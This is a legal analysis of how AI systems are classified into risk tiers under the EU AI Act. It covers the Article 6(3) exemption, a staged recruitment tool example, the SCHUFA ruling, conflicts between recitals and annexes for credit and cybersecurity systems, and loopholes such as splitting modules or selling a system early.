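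The journal version of *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants received information on the risk categories in advance and had time to reread it. But they had only a one-sentence description of each system and spent about a minute and a half on each.

Raters with more to read have agreed more often on related tasks. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether fictional high-risk systems complied with the Act. Three experts read each of 120 documents, and their alpha was 0.651, though one credit-scoring document received a 1 and two 5s on a five-point scale. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), raters who sorted the Act's high-risk requirements into three categories reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69. Neither task involved choosing a tier, so these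 results can at most suggest that Hanif and colleagues' low scores partly reflect the very short descriptions in their study.

A high kappa means little if the raters were not independent. In the German startup study, the kappa between the models' labels and the reviewers' final labels was 0.84, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement, but the reviewers had seen the models' answers before choosing those labels.

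Alpha can also understate agreement. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), five AI ethics experts rated compliance requirements drafted by a software tool. For correctness, 91% of the pairs of ratings fell on the same side of the pass mark, but alpha was −0.13 because almost every rating was high, which made small differences count heavily. Studies should therefore report the raw percentage of agreement as well as alpha.

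### Missing facts and unclear law

Classifiers can settle a disagreement about the facts of a system by asking the provider, but they need guidance or a court ruling to settle one about the law.

Many of the German startups that nobody could classify seem to have been hard to place because facts were missing. One had an AI agent that scans the world's news, but it was unclear from the description whether the agent writes its own text, which would bring transparency duties, or only picks out articles. Another sold motion-tracking software without making clear whether it could identify individuals. The startups could probably have answered both questions in a phone call.

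Liebl and Klein's cases were more often unclear because of the law. They could not tell whether "critical infrastructure" had a national or a European meaning, or whether a company legally required to look for money laundering does so "on behalf of" a public authority. They also asked whether AI that predicts when a machine needs maintenance is part of that machine. More facts about the systems would not have answered these questions. The employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study knew their own systems far better than an outside researcher would, and almost a third of those who worked alone still had trouble.

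Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also asked their five experts, none of them lawyers, to classify two open-source systems under the amended Act. All five put a hiring system in the high-risk tier. They split over a medical imaging system that also predicts body statistics from scans: three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell, so only three of the ten pairs of experts agreed. The researchers had picked this system because the fact that decided its tier was open to dispute, so the split does not represent AI systems in general. The experts had also seen the software tool's output before they answered.

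The documentation for both systems was thin. The software tool, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, could not find 38 of the 44 facts it looked for on the hiring tool, or 39 on the imaging tool. The experts agreed about the hiring tool anyway, because ranking CVs is enough to decide its tier. For the imaging tool, two experts objected that the documentation alone did not support applying the rule on biometric categorisation that had made it high-risk. A better model would not help if the provider never wrote down the deciding fact. But missing facts may not explain why one expert thought the imaging tool was prohibited. That expert may have read the law differently. None of these studies separated the two causes, which would require giving several lawyers the same complete set of facts, having them classify the system separately, and counting the disagreements that remained.

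## The exemption for listed systems that do not influence decisions

The Article 6(3) exemption exists because software with the same listed use can do very different things. For example, one program used in recruitment emails job applicants to confirm that their applications arrived, while another rejects half the applicants. Only the second seems to need a conformity assessment.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This test applies where the system meets any one of four conditions. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

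The articles do not define material influence. Recital 53 explains it as an impact on the substance of a decision, and therefore on its outcome, whether a person or a machine decides. This explanation carries less weight than a definition in an article would.

### The four conditions

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For each condition, it gives examples of systems that meet it and systems that do not.

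| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding |
| (b) Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Replacing a finished plan with a substantially different one |
| (c) Detecting patterns in decisions | Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data | Looking for unusual hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
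| (d) Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

Condition (a) depends on whether the software makes a value judgement, however complex the task. Software for visa files remains exempt if it scans documents, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them by value or suggests what the official should do next.

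Condition (b) requires a person to have finished the work before the software improves it. The Commission adds that the improvement must not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. That requirement is hard to reconcile with error-checking, which the Commission lists as an acceptable use. If software flags an arithmetic mistake in a benefits decision and the official corrects it, the claimant receives a different amount. The Commission could reply that the official made the change, but a provider could say the same of software that proposes an entirely different decision.

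Condition (c) allows software a larger role. It can compare a finished assessment with earlier ones and prompt a person to reconsider, who may then change the result. But the person has to go back to the evidence behind the original assessment, and the software must not work out criteria from old decisions and propose a new assessment itself. The non-exempt system in the table might well meet this condition, but it is excluded because it profiles the recruiters.

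Condition (d) covers tasks that come before the assessment and provide only general input to it. For example, software can give an official handling a benefits claim references to the relevant law and internal guidelines. Once the software evaluates that particular claim, the Commission considers its role "decisive" and no longer preparatory.

Providers cannot avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a product into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission treats the modules as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The Commission is less clear about AI agents, which carry out linked actions on their own. Paragraph 75 of the draft covers agents whose components together serve a listed purpose, while paragraph 90 seems to deny the exemption to any system that is part of an agentic one. Paragraph 75 gives the more sensible result, since paragraph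 90, read literally, would make an interview scheduler high-risk if it ran inside an agent that otherwise only booked travel.

### The bar on profiling

The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. AI is always automated, so the provider only has to check whether the system uses personal data to evaluate a person. The Commission does not count customs software that estimates a shipment's risk from its route and container number as profiling. Grouping people by age or height can be profiling, depending on the purpose.

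The bar is absolute, so a provider cannot exempt a profiling system by showing that it has little influence on decisions. It also protects everyone the system evaluates, including the recruiters in the table. Many of the uses in Annex III involve judging individuals, such as students, borrowers, asylum seekers and suspects. For those uses, the four conditions apply mostly to clerical software and to tools that analyse a case without evaluating a person.

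### A recruitment tool in four versions

Suppose the company that sells recruitment software to a supermarket chain develops its product in four stages.

The first version files each CV under the vacancy that the applicant named. Because it processes job applications, the provider should assume that it has a listed use. But it sorts them into fixed categories using what applicants wrote and does not evaluate the applicants. This is a narrow procedural task, so the tool is exempt.

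The second version also extracts each applicant's degrees, past employers and years of experience into a database that recruiters can search. The Commission exempts almost exactly this product. It calls the task "narrow procedural", which is condition (a), but cites condition (d). Yet it classifies as high-risk a tool that searches CV databases and websites and shortlists people who match a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience.

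A recruiter who searches the supermarket's database for people with five years in retail also gets a list of matches. If the software has misread an applicant's part-time job and recorded only three years, the applicant will be missing from the list, and probably nobody will notice. The effect on the applicant is the same with either product.

The second version's tier therefore depends on what "materially influencing" means. The tool is high-risk if the phrase covers determining whom recruiters can find, but exempt if it covers only output that assesses candidates, a reading that the Commission's database example supports. A small addition, such as inferring "leadership skills" from a CV, could still make the tool high-risk, because it would then be close to producing the "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" that the Commission considers high-risk.

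The third version ranks applicants by how well they suit the job, and it is high-risk on any plausible reading. Ranking people by their likely performance is profiling, so the system cannot be exempt even if it meets one of the conditions. Without the profiling rule, it would still fail two of them, because the Commission does not count scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or evaluating individual cases as a preparatory one. Recruiters' freedom to ignore the ranking doesn't change the result if they use it as a main input.

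The fourth version recommends one person to hire. It is in the same tier as the third, because the high-risk tier covers both software that influences a decision and software that practically makes it.

Under the Commission's approach, the product changes tier when it starts to rank people, whereas under a broader reading of influence it does so when recruiters start to search its extracted data.

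### Whether the opening test adds anything

In paragraph 88 of the draft, the Commission supports two readings of Article 6(3). It writes that there is "no separate or independent assessment" of risk beyond the four conditions, and accepts that an exempt system may still carry some risk. A few sentences later, it adds that the conditions must be interpreted in light of the opening test, so an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome.

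On the first reading, the conditions are a checklist. The legislators have decided that systems meeting one of them are safe enough, so the provider only has to show that its system performs one of these tasks and does not need to study how recruiters use the output. A regulator who disagrees can dispute the description of the task, but not the remaining risk.

On the second reading, each condition contains a limit on influence. Recital 53 gives detecting duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task. Suppose the first version of the recruitment tool also removes duplicate applications, and sometimes deletes an application because two applicants share a name. The tool is exempt on the checklist reading because it detects duplicates, but it is high-risk on the second reading because deleting someone's application affects whether they get the job. The Commission's visa example fits the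 second reading better, since that software may mark duplicates but must not hide documents.

The Act's wording is ambiguous. The opening test "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled", which could mean that meeting one condition is enough for the exemption, or that it only allows the provider to go on to the test. The version Parliament approved in March 2024 had "this shall be the case where" instead, which favours the first reading. The wording changed in the final linguistic revision, which is not supposed to alter the substance. A provider could cite the earlier version as evidence of what the legislators agreed, and a regulator could reply that only the published text is law.

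The two halves of paragraph 88 are compatible if influence helps define each condition rather than adding a fifth requirement. This seems the best reading, but it makes the exemption less predictable than a checklist, because the provider would have to consider how people will use the output, which it may not know before the sale.

The opening test can narrow the exemption but not widen it. The Commission treats the four conditions as exhaustive, so a harmless system that meets none of them is still high-risk. In one of its examples, software that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter chooses the required qualifications but high-risk if the software chooses them. Even a provider with good evidence that recruiters always rewrite the software's list would have to show that the software meets one of the conditions.

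It is also unclear how much influence is material. The Commission treats a recruitment tool as carrying out a listed evaluation if it "appreciably influences" decisions. But when the Commission explains why a recommendation is not preparatory, it refers to a "decisive role". A tool that has some effect on decisions but rarely determines them could therefore be exempt or not, depending on which standard applies.

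### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under data protection law in its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023, the day before negotiators reached agreement on the AI Act. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied scores while its customers made the decisions.

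Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court held that a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges also worried that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because they would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only the credit agency could give.

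The ruling makes it harder for a provider to argue that its software has no material influence because a person signs the final decision. The Commission similarly counts software for managing workers as making decisions even if a manager formally takes them, so long as the manager "significantly relies" on the output.

But the two tests have different thresholds. If an employer gives the third version's ranking the same weight as an interview and references, the employer probably doesn't draw strongly on it in the Court's sense, yet the ranking still materially influences who gets the job. So a provider cannot prove that its system is exempt just by showing that the output is not a decision under SCHUFA.

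The Court could also look at what banks usually did with the scores, while an AI provider has to classify its system before customers use it. High-risk status gives the provider duties such as testing and documentation, whereas Article 22 bans the decision unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person usually has a right to have a human reconsider the decision. If the supermarket chain automatically hired whomever the fourth version recommended, it would have to comply with Article 22 as well as the AI Act.

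The ruling doesn't affect the tier of credit scores, because scoring people is profiling and can never be exempt. It matters more as a sign of how the Court, which also has the final word on the AI Act, may interpret "materially influencing". The Court read "decision" broadly to prevent a gap in protection, which suggests that it would prefer the second reading of paragraph 88 to a checklist. However, the GDPR has no equivalent of the four conditions, and the Court could decide that the legislators drew a more precise line in the AI Act.

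### How the exemption entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every system with a listed use as high-risk. In December 2022, the Council proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's position of June 2023 made listed systems high-risk only if they posed a significant risk. Providers who thought their system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object. In the autumn of 2023, negotiators settled on a list of conditions for exemption, which providers apply to their own systems.

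More than a hundred civil society organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, asked the legislators in September 2023 to drop the exemption and return to the original proposal. They objected mainly that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. They also expected the exemption to create legal uncertainty and to put companies that classified their systems honestly at a disadvantage. According to press reports in October 2023, Parliament's own lawyers also warned that the conditions could exempt systems that posed a significant risk.

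Supporters of the exemption also had a reasonable case. Under the 2021 proposal, a tool that converts CVs between file formats could have been subject to the same rules as one that ranks applicants. The final text still lets providers assess whether their own systems qualify for the exemption, but it excludes systems that profile people and requires providers to record and register their use of the exemption. It omits the three-month review that Parliament had wanted.

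### Written reasons and the public register

The Commission expects the written assessment required by Article 6(4) to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the use is on the list, state which exemption condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile people. The Commission does not ask for evidence of how customers act on the output, although their actions may determine whether the influence is material.

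The duties to record and register apply only to systems whose use is listed in Annex III. The Commission considers software that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording to be outside the list, so its provider has nothing to record or register. Software that schedules interviews or sends applicants a personalised confirmation email is listed but exempt, so its provider must still record and register it. A provider of a simple tool therefore has a reason to argue that the tool's use isn't listed, and if it does, no entry in the register will alert the authorities to that choice.

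In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempt systems but keep the written assessment. It presented this as a way to reduce the burden on companies that had assessed their own systems as not high-risk. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in a joint opinion in January 2026. They argued that it would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption when they were not entitled to it.

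EU legislators kept the register, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in recital 22 of the final Omnibus. Authorities can demand a provider's reasons, but without a register they would first have to find out that the system exists.

The entries will contain less than the 2024 Act required, though. The Omnibus deletes two items from the list in Annex VIII: a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the member states where it is available. The provider still has to state the system's purpose and the condition it relies on. A rejected applicant who looks up the recruitment tool could learn that its provider considers it a "preparatory task", but not why. A national authority could not tell from the entry whether the tool is available in its country. Dropping the summary saves companies little work, because they still have to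 write the full assessment.

### Responses to the draft guidelines

Companies and civil society groups both complain that the draft guidelines are unclear. Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups see continuing legal uncertainty and fear that too many systems, including general-purpose AI, will end up in the high-risk tier. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, wants clearer interpretations of key provisions. It warns that several examples could cause the Act to be applied inconsistently, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

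The Commission can do only part of what business groups might want on the exemption. The Act itself bars exempting systems that profile people, and the final guidelines cannot relax that bar, so tools that rank or score people will stay high-risk. The examples in the guidelines are easier to fix. The Commission could start by explaining why only one of the two recruitment tools that search for candidates by years of experience is exempt.

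## When recitals and annexes say different things

The phrase "materially influencing" helps determine whether a listed system can leave the high-risk tier, but only a recital explains it. Some recitals also exclude systems from the tier even though the articles and annexes appear to cover them. A company that relies on such an exclusion risks a court giving it little weight.

### What a recital can and cannot do

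The basic rule comes from *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), a decision of the Court of Justice of the European Communities. Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the insemination of four cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed so heavily muscled that its calves more often need a Caesarean delivery. An EU directive barred member states from obstructing the use of bulls that another member state had tested and accepted, and Belgium had accepted these bulls. But a recital in the directive called for breeding bulls to be free from hereditary defects, and the Swedish court asked whether Sweden could ban the breed on that basis.

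The Court held that a preamble has "no binding legal force" and that nobody can use it as a ground for departing from a law's actual provisions. The judges added that the recital and the directive did not really conflict, because the directive used the official tests to keep out hereditary defects.

The same court's *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) was a dispute over the classification of cheese. A German company had collected an export refund on cheese it declared as Gouda and exported to Yugoslavia. Customs officials later demanded the money back because the cheese was for processing, and a recital described the refunds as calculated for products "intended for direct consumption". The Court repeated the rule from *Nilsson* and added that a recital cannot justify reading a provision "in a manner clearly contrary" to its wording. The cheese could qualify for a refund if its type and composition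 matched a code on the refund list. The Court used the same formula in 2019 in *Puppinck* (C-418/18 P), a case about a European citizens' initiative.

If an article can be read in two ways, a recital can help a court choose between them. Recitals can also supply examples. *A NIS2 pan-European registry for identifying and classifying essential and important entities* (2025) describes one from NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. The directive's articles allow for sector-specific EU laws without mentioning DORA, the law on digital resilience in finance, but recital 28 names it. The paper concludes that recitals can help authorities with difficult classifications even though they are not binding.

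*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies use their own models internally, applies the Court's limit to the AI Act. It argues that the Act can cover a system once a company puts it into service in the EU for its own use, even if the company never sells it. The paper rejects a possible reading of Recital 25 that would exempt some internal uses, because this would turn the recital into an exception to Article 2(8). It also cites an EU drafting rule that recitals "shall not contain normative provisions".

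By that rule, several sentences in the AI Act's recitals are in the wrong place.

| Subject | Binding text | Recital |
|---|---|---|
| Models that calculate capital | Annex III, point 5(b): the only exception to credit scoring is fraud detection | 58: "should not be considered" high-risk |
| Fraud detection in life and health insurance | Annex III, point 5(c): no exception | 58: "should not be considered" high-risk |
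| Material influence | Article 6(3): no definition | 53: an impact on the substance of a decision |
| Cybersecurity components | Annex III, point 2 and Article 3(14): no exclusion | 55: not safety components if solely for cybersecurity |
| Automation and user assistance | Article 6(1a): only their "non-safety related aspects" are outside | 7 of the Omnibus: systems solely for these functions are outside |

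### Credit models with two purposes

The credit example involves the most money. Point 5(b) makes systems high-risk if they are meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except for those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Recital 58 also exempts fraud detection, but it adds an exemption for systems that EU law provides for "to calculate credit institutions' and insurance undertakings' capital requirements".

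Banks must hold capital against the risk that borrowers will not repay. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can estimate that risk with its own models, an arrangement called the internal ratings-based approach. To get permission, the bank must meet the use test in Article 144(1)(b) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, the main EU law on bank capital. The ratings and loss estimates it uses to calculate its capital must also play an essential role in how it manages risk and approves credit. Without this test, a bank could use an optimistic model to calculate its capital and a realistic one to decide whom to lend to.

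So banking law pushes banks towards using the same ratings for both jobs. For loans to individuals, that puts the model inside point 5(b) because of the lending and inside the recital's exclusion because of the capital. (Models that rate only companies raise no such problem, since point 5(b) is about natural persons.)

A bank has a decent argument for the exclusion. Recital 58 does not require that a model be used only to calculate capital. The legislators singled out capital models in a field where the use test already applied, and the exclusion would cover little if it ended once a bank used its model as banking law requires. But *Nilsson* is a serious obstacle, because point 5(b) contains one exception and the bank would be using a recital to add another. A rejected mortgage applicant is also no better off if the model used to assess them also calculates the bank's capital.

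In section 3.5.5 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission sides with the annex. A model used both to evaluate creditworthiness and to calculate capital requirements is high-risk, whichever purpose is the main one. But the Commission uses the recital to interpret "creditworthiness". A model that only calculates the risk of a portfolio of personal loans for capital purposes is outside point 5(b), even though estimating how likely each borrower is to default sounds a lot like evaluating creditworthiness. This is a permissible use of a recital because point 5 concerns access to essential services, and a calculation that affects only the bank's capital does not decide whether anyone gets a loan.

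An exception has more effect when it is in the annex. Fraud detection systems, for example, have an allowance that capital models do not. According to the Commission, a system whose main purpose is to detect fraud stays outside point 5(b) even if its output is later used in a credit assessment.

Insurance has a smaller version of the same problem. Point 5(c), on risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, has no fraud exception, although recital 58 refers to fraud detection in financial services generally. The Commission again follows the annex. It treats a pricing system with a fraud-detection feature as high-risk, and excludes the feature only if it amounts to a separate system.

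### One system or two

The draft relies on the same idea to let banks keep a capital system out of the high-risk category. If a bank has one system for capital and another for credit scoring, the Commission regards only the scoring system as high-risk, even if one takes the other's output as an input. Whether they count as two systems depends on a case-by-case assessment, for which providers and authorities may have to describe the hardware and software, objectives, inputs and outputs, and connections to other systems.

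Suppose a bank's capital model estimates that a mortgage applicant has a 4% chance of defaulting. A second system combines that estimate with the applicant's income and recommends refusing the mortgage. Under paragraph 325 of the draft, only the second system is high-risk. But the estimate may have determined the recommendation, and paragraph 75, the rule against splitting a product into modules, would then make the two a single high-risk system. The bank would cite paragraph 325, which is specific to banking, and the authority could cite paragraph 75. The final guidelines should explain which paragraph prevails, because this arrangement is likely to be common under the use test.

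High-risk status would be less of a burden for these models than it first appears. Where a score has several purposes, the Commission would limit the compliance assessment to the high-risk one. Testing a changed version of an approved capital model outside live operations would not count as putting it into service until the bank has approval for the change. The Commission would use banking law's definition of a material change to judge whether a model already in use when the rules start to apply has changed enough to be covered. A bank that changes such a model enough to need new approval from its supervisor would therefore probably bring it under the AI Act.

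### What the finance industry argued

Before the draft existed, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, had answered a Commission questionnaire in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025). It pointed out that supervisors already validate and monitor credit-scoring models, and asked the Commission to avoid duplicate requirements. This is a fair point about cost, but it supports coordinating the two sets of rules more than it supports excluding the models. A supervisor checking whether a bank has enough capital mainly wants to know whether the model predicts losses correctly, and may be less concerned with whether a particular applicant got a fair hearing.

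AFME also argued that a traditional credit model based on logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is not an AI system if people choose its variables and it does not change after deployment. If that is right, many older models fall outside point 5(b), and recital 58 is irrelevant to them. But under Article 3(1), an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so a fixed model can still qualify. AFME's argument is stronger where it relies on how much of the model people built by hand.

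In a June 2025 questionnaire, the Commission asked for examples of systems that could fall under "the exception" in point 5 and recital 58, and listed capital calculations as one category of exception. AFME offered only an anti-fraud tool. By May 2026, the Commission had concluded that point 5(b) contains a single exception, for fraud, and that the sentence on capital merely clarifies what the point covers. A bank that had based its plans on the questionnaire would have had to redo them.

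### Material influence in recital 53

Recital 53 equates "materially" with having an impact on the substance of a decision. Because the recital defines a term and excludes nothing, it raises a different question, which is whether the definition fits the word.

Taken literally, this sets no minimum. A tool that contributes 5% of a loan applicant's score has some impact on the substance, so its influence is material. Under the recital, "material" means "relating to substance", as opposed to form or procedure. The word can have that meaning, and the Court allows a recital to settle which of a word's possible meanings applies. This answers the objection a provider could raise, that "materially" normally means "to a considerable degree" and the recital in effect deletes the word from the article.

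AFME asked about this too, using the example of a tool that screens personal loan applications before a person decides: "What percentage of influence is considered material?" On the literal reading of recital 53, there is no percentage, because the test concerns the kind of influence and not the amount. The answer would not have helped in this case, because AFME also indicated that the tool profiles applicants, which rules out the exemption.

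### Cybersecurity and recital 55

Under point 2 of Annex III, AI systems are high-risk if they are safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water and electricity. Recital 55 excludes components that are solely for cybersecurity. Neither the annex nor the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) contains this exclusion.

Suppose a waterworks uses AI to detect intruders in its computer network. The software misses an attack, and the attacker changes the amount of chlorine in the water. The provider would rely on recital 55 because the software was solely for cybersecurity, while an authority would rely on Article 3(14), which covers any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

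The European Union's Omnibus of July 2026 made the provider's position harder to defend. New Article 6(1a) excludes certain functions from the definition of "safety component", but not cybersecurity. Article 6(1b) provides that systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify" as safety components. The provider's best reply is that the attacker endangered people and the software's failure to detect the attack did not. If courts read "endangers" as covering only direct effects, the article and the recital are compatible, much as the directive and its recital were in *Nilsson*. If courts include indirect effects, the article prevails over the recital. A provider of such software should probably not treat recital 55 as a safe harbour.

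### The new definition of "safety component"

The definition of "safety component" also decides many cases on the product route. Under the old definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition did not explain what a safety function was. In its 2025 questionnaire, the Commission listed eight kinds of component, including software that detects worn parts and software that only optimises performance, and asked which met the definition.

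The European Union's legislators kept both alternatives and defined the first. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. In recital 7, the legislators add that this is the purpose "as determined by the provider". The new Article 3(14) omits those words, but this makes little difference because the Act already defines intended purpose by the provider's own documents.

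The phrase settles some arguments. An authority can no longer claim that a lift's music system has a safety function just because a lift is a regulated product. But in harder cases it moves the dispute to the second alternative, where the provider's description does not decide the matter.

A company might build software into lifts that uses vibrations to predict which parts need replacing, and market it as a way to reduce service visits. The software's stated purpose is efficiency, so by the company's account it has no safety function. But if building managers replace parts only when the software recommends it, a missed brake fault could injure someone. The company might answer that each lift has a second, mechanical brake and regular inspections, so a software failure alone endangers nobody. That is an engineering claim the parties could test, which makes it more useful to argue about than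 the meaning of "safety function". The company's marketing would not settle it.

The amendment has also created a new mismatch. Under Recital 7, systems intended solely for user assistance, service efficiency, automation and similar functions have no safety function. Article 6(1a) excludes only the "non-safety related aspects" of these functions. Software that automatically closes a lift's doors is solely for automation, so it seems to fall outside the definition under the recital alone. Under the article, it matters whether closing the doors is a safety-related aspect of automation, and it plainly can be. The recital also refers to what a system is intended for, while the article refers to what it is "used" for, which may depend on the customer. The article prevails on both points.

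Under the European Union's amended Article 113, the new exclusions apply to critical infrastructure on the listed-use route from 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an entry in a database of digital policy, dates the exclusions to 2 August 2028, which is correct for the product route but not for this one.

### Binding rules or guidance

Legislators have good reasons to keep some detail out of the articles. They cannot foresee every product, and the Commission can add an example to its guidelines without a new law. Recitals also help negotiators compromise when they cannot agree on a rule. One side gets its preferred wording in the article, the other gets a sentence in the preamble, and the law passes. Without that compromise, there might be no agreement, or an article so vague that it would cause even more disputes.

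Guidance is more flexible than legislation only if someone updates it, and its flexibility has been disappointing so far. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the Omnibus entered into force just over eight months after the Commission proposed it. The Commission has spent far longer on the classification guidelines, on which it first consulted in June 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the approaching high-risk deadline forced the legislators to hurry, and the Commission had reason to wait for their amendments.

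When legislators compromise through recitals, companies and authorities can each quote an official sentence in their favour, and they may not find out which one counts until a court decides. This uncertainty also exposes providers to different risks. A provider that relies on a generous recital and loses has sold a high-risk system without the required assessment, while a more cautious competitor may have paid for an assessment it didn't need.

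Binding text can be unclear, as the old definition of "safety component" shows, but a company can at least see from it whether an exclusion exists. It makes sense to put definitions and exclusions in the articles and annexes, and to leave worked examples to guidelines. For capital models, this might not require another Omnibus, because the Commission can amend Annex III by delegated act if the conditions in Article 7 are met. An exception in point 5(b) for models used "solely" to calculate capital would make the Commission's current reading binding. Banks and authorities would still have to argue about whether a rating model and the scoring system it feeds are one system or two.

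## How firms can choose a lighter category

A bank can choose whether to build its capital model and its scoring tool as one system or two, and separating them can keep part of its software out of the high-risk tier. If it separates them only for that reason, it is engaging in regulatory arbitrage, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) defines as structuring an activity to take advantage of gaps or differences in the law. For Victor Fleischer, a legal scholar whose work the post discusses, the important gap is between a deal's economic substance and its legal treatment. For example, a company that needs cash may sell its customers' future payments instead of borrowing against them, so that its accounts show less debt. An AI provider does something similar when it moves its product to a lower tier without much changing the product's functions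 or risks.

Tiers are supposed to encourage firms to remove risky functions, which is different from arbitrage. If the company that sells recruitment software to the supermarket chain deletes the ranking feature and leaves software that only files CVs by vacancy, it escapes the high-risk duties because the software can no longer push a good applicant to the bottom of a list. If it keeps the ranking and calls it a "suggested reading order", applicants face the same risk as before. A useful test is whether the change affects the people the law protects.

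### Rewording, reviewers and modules

The easiest way for a firm to seek a lighter category is to reword the product's intended purpose. As with general-purpose assistants, the European Commission reads all of the provider's material together, so one leftover sales demonstration can defeat a careful rewording. Under paragraph 78 of the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk before anyone uses it, so the provider cannot rely on the argument that nobody has used the tool for hiring yet. A company that cannot mention hiring will also struggle to sell to personnel departments, so rewording works best when customers already know what the product is for.

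A provider can also add a human reviewer, such as a recruiter who must click "approve" before the supermarket's software rejects anyone. As with the triage chatbot, the tool stays on the list of high-risk uses. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so adding a reviewer is a step towards complying with the high-risk rules.

A human reviewer can support a claim to the Article 6(3) exemption, but only as evidence that the software's task is minor. Paragraph 71 rules out exempting a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The point at which people do their work matters more than how many people are involved. The exemption may be justified if recruiters assess every applicant first and the software then checks their finished notes for contradictions, because this gives the software a smaller role. Having recruiters approve 200 of the software's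 rankings in a morning does not reduce its role.

Splitting a system is harder to police. Paragraph 76 of the Commission's guidelines makes an exception to the rule against dividing a product into modules for functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not structure or feed the outputs that influence a decision. An interview scheduler sold alongside a ranking tool would probably qualify, but a CV parser that supplies the ranking tool with each applicant's years of experience would not. The Commission would exempt nearly the same parser if recruiters only used it to search a database. A provider that sells the parser on its own may therefore not know the parser's tier until it knows what customers will connect it to.

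The rule also works better against one company than against several. If the supermarket buys its parser from one supplier and its scoring module from another, then connects them itself, the combination is high-risk, but neither supplier designed it. The supermarket may well be the combined system's provider. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system already had to agree in writing with its provider on what information and technical help they would give. The European Union's Omnibus now allows fines for breaching that duty, which helps the supermarket a little, but only once somebody has accepted that the combined system is high-risk.

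### A sole trader scored on business data

Several entries in Annex III, including point 5(b) on credit scoring, cover only the evaluation of "natural persons", meaning people, not companies. A lender's software that scores only companies is therefore outside point 5(b).

Sole traders are harder to classify because they are both people and businesses. In paragraph 73, the European Commission counts them as natural persons even when they act commercially. But in the example directly below, the Commission concludes that a system that scores the owner of a small business that is not a legal entity does not evaluate a natural person if the system uses only business data.

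A self-employed hairdresser has no separate company that could borrow instead. If the software scores the business badly, the hairdresser is refused the loan, and one who does get a loan usually has to repay it from personal savings if the salon fails. When the owner works alone, weekly takings can also reveal personal events such as a long illness or the birth of a child. Leaving out household spending protects some of the hairdresser's privacy, but a mistaken refusal is just as harmful.

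In the next example, a company's owner personally backs a loan to the company. The Commission places the assessment of the owner outside point 5(b) because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. But if the Commission also judged the hairdresser's case by who gets the money, the system would be high-risk, whatever data it used.

This may be the easiest loophole in the draft for a provider to use. It could sell lenders a "business data only" version of its scoring tool, keep most of the predictive power, and cite an official example in its defence. The wording of point 5(b) weakens that defence, since it refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons and not to the type of data. Data protection law would still apply, because information about a sole trader's business is usually information about an identifiable person. The Commission could close the loophole by deleting the example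 or limiting it to businesses whose debts are legally separate from their owners'.

### One early sale

A provider can also avoid the high-risk duties by selling early, because systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the European Union's Omnibus, a single unit is enough. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling copies of the same type and model after the rules take effect on 2 December, with no additional requirements or certification.

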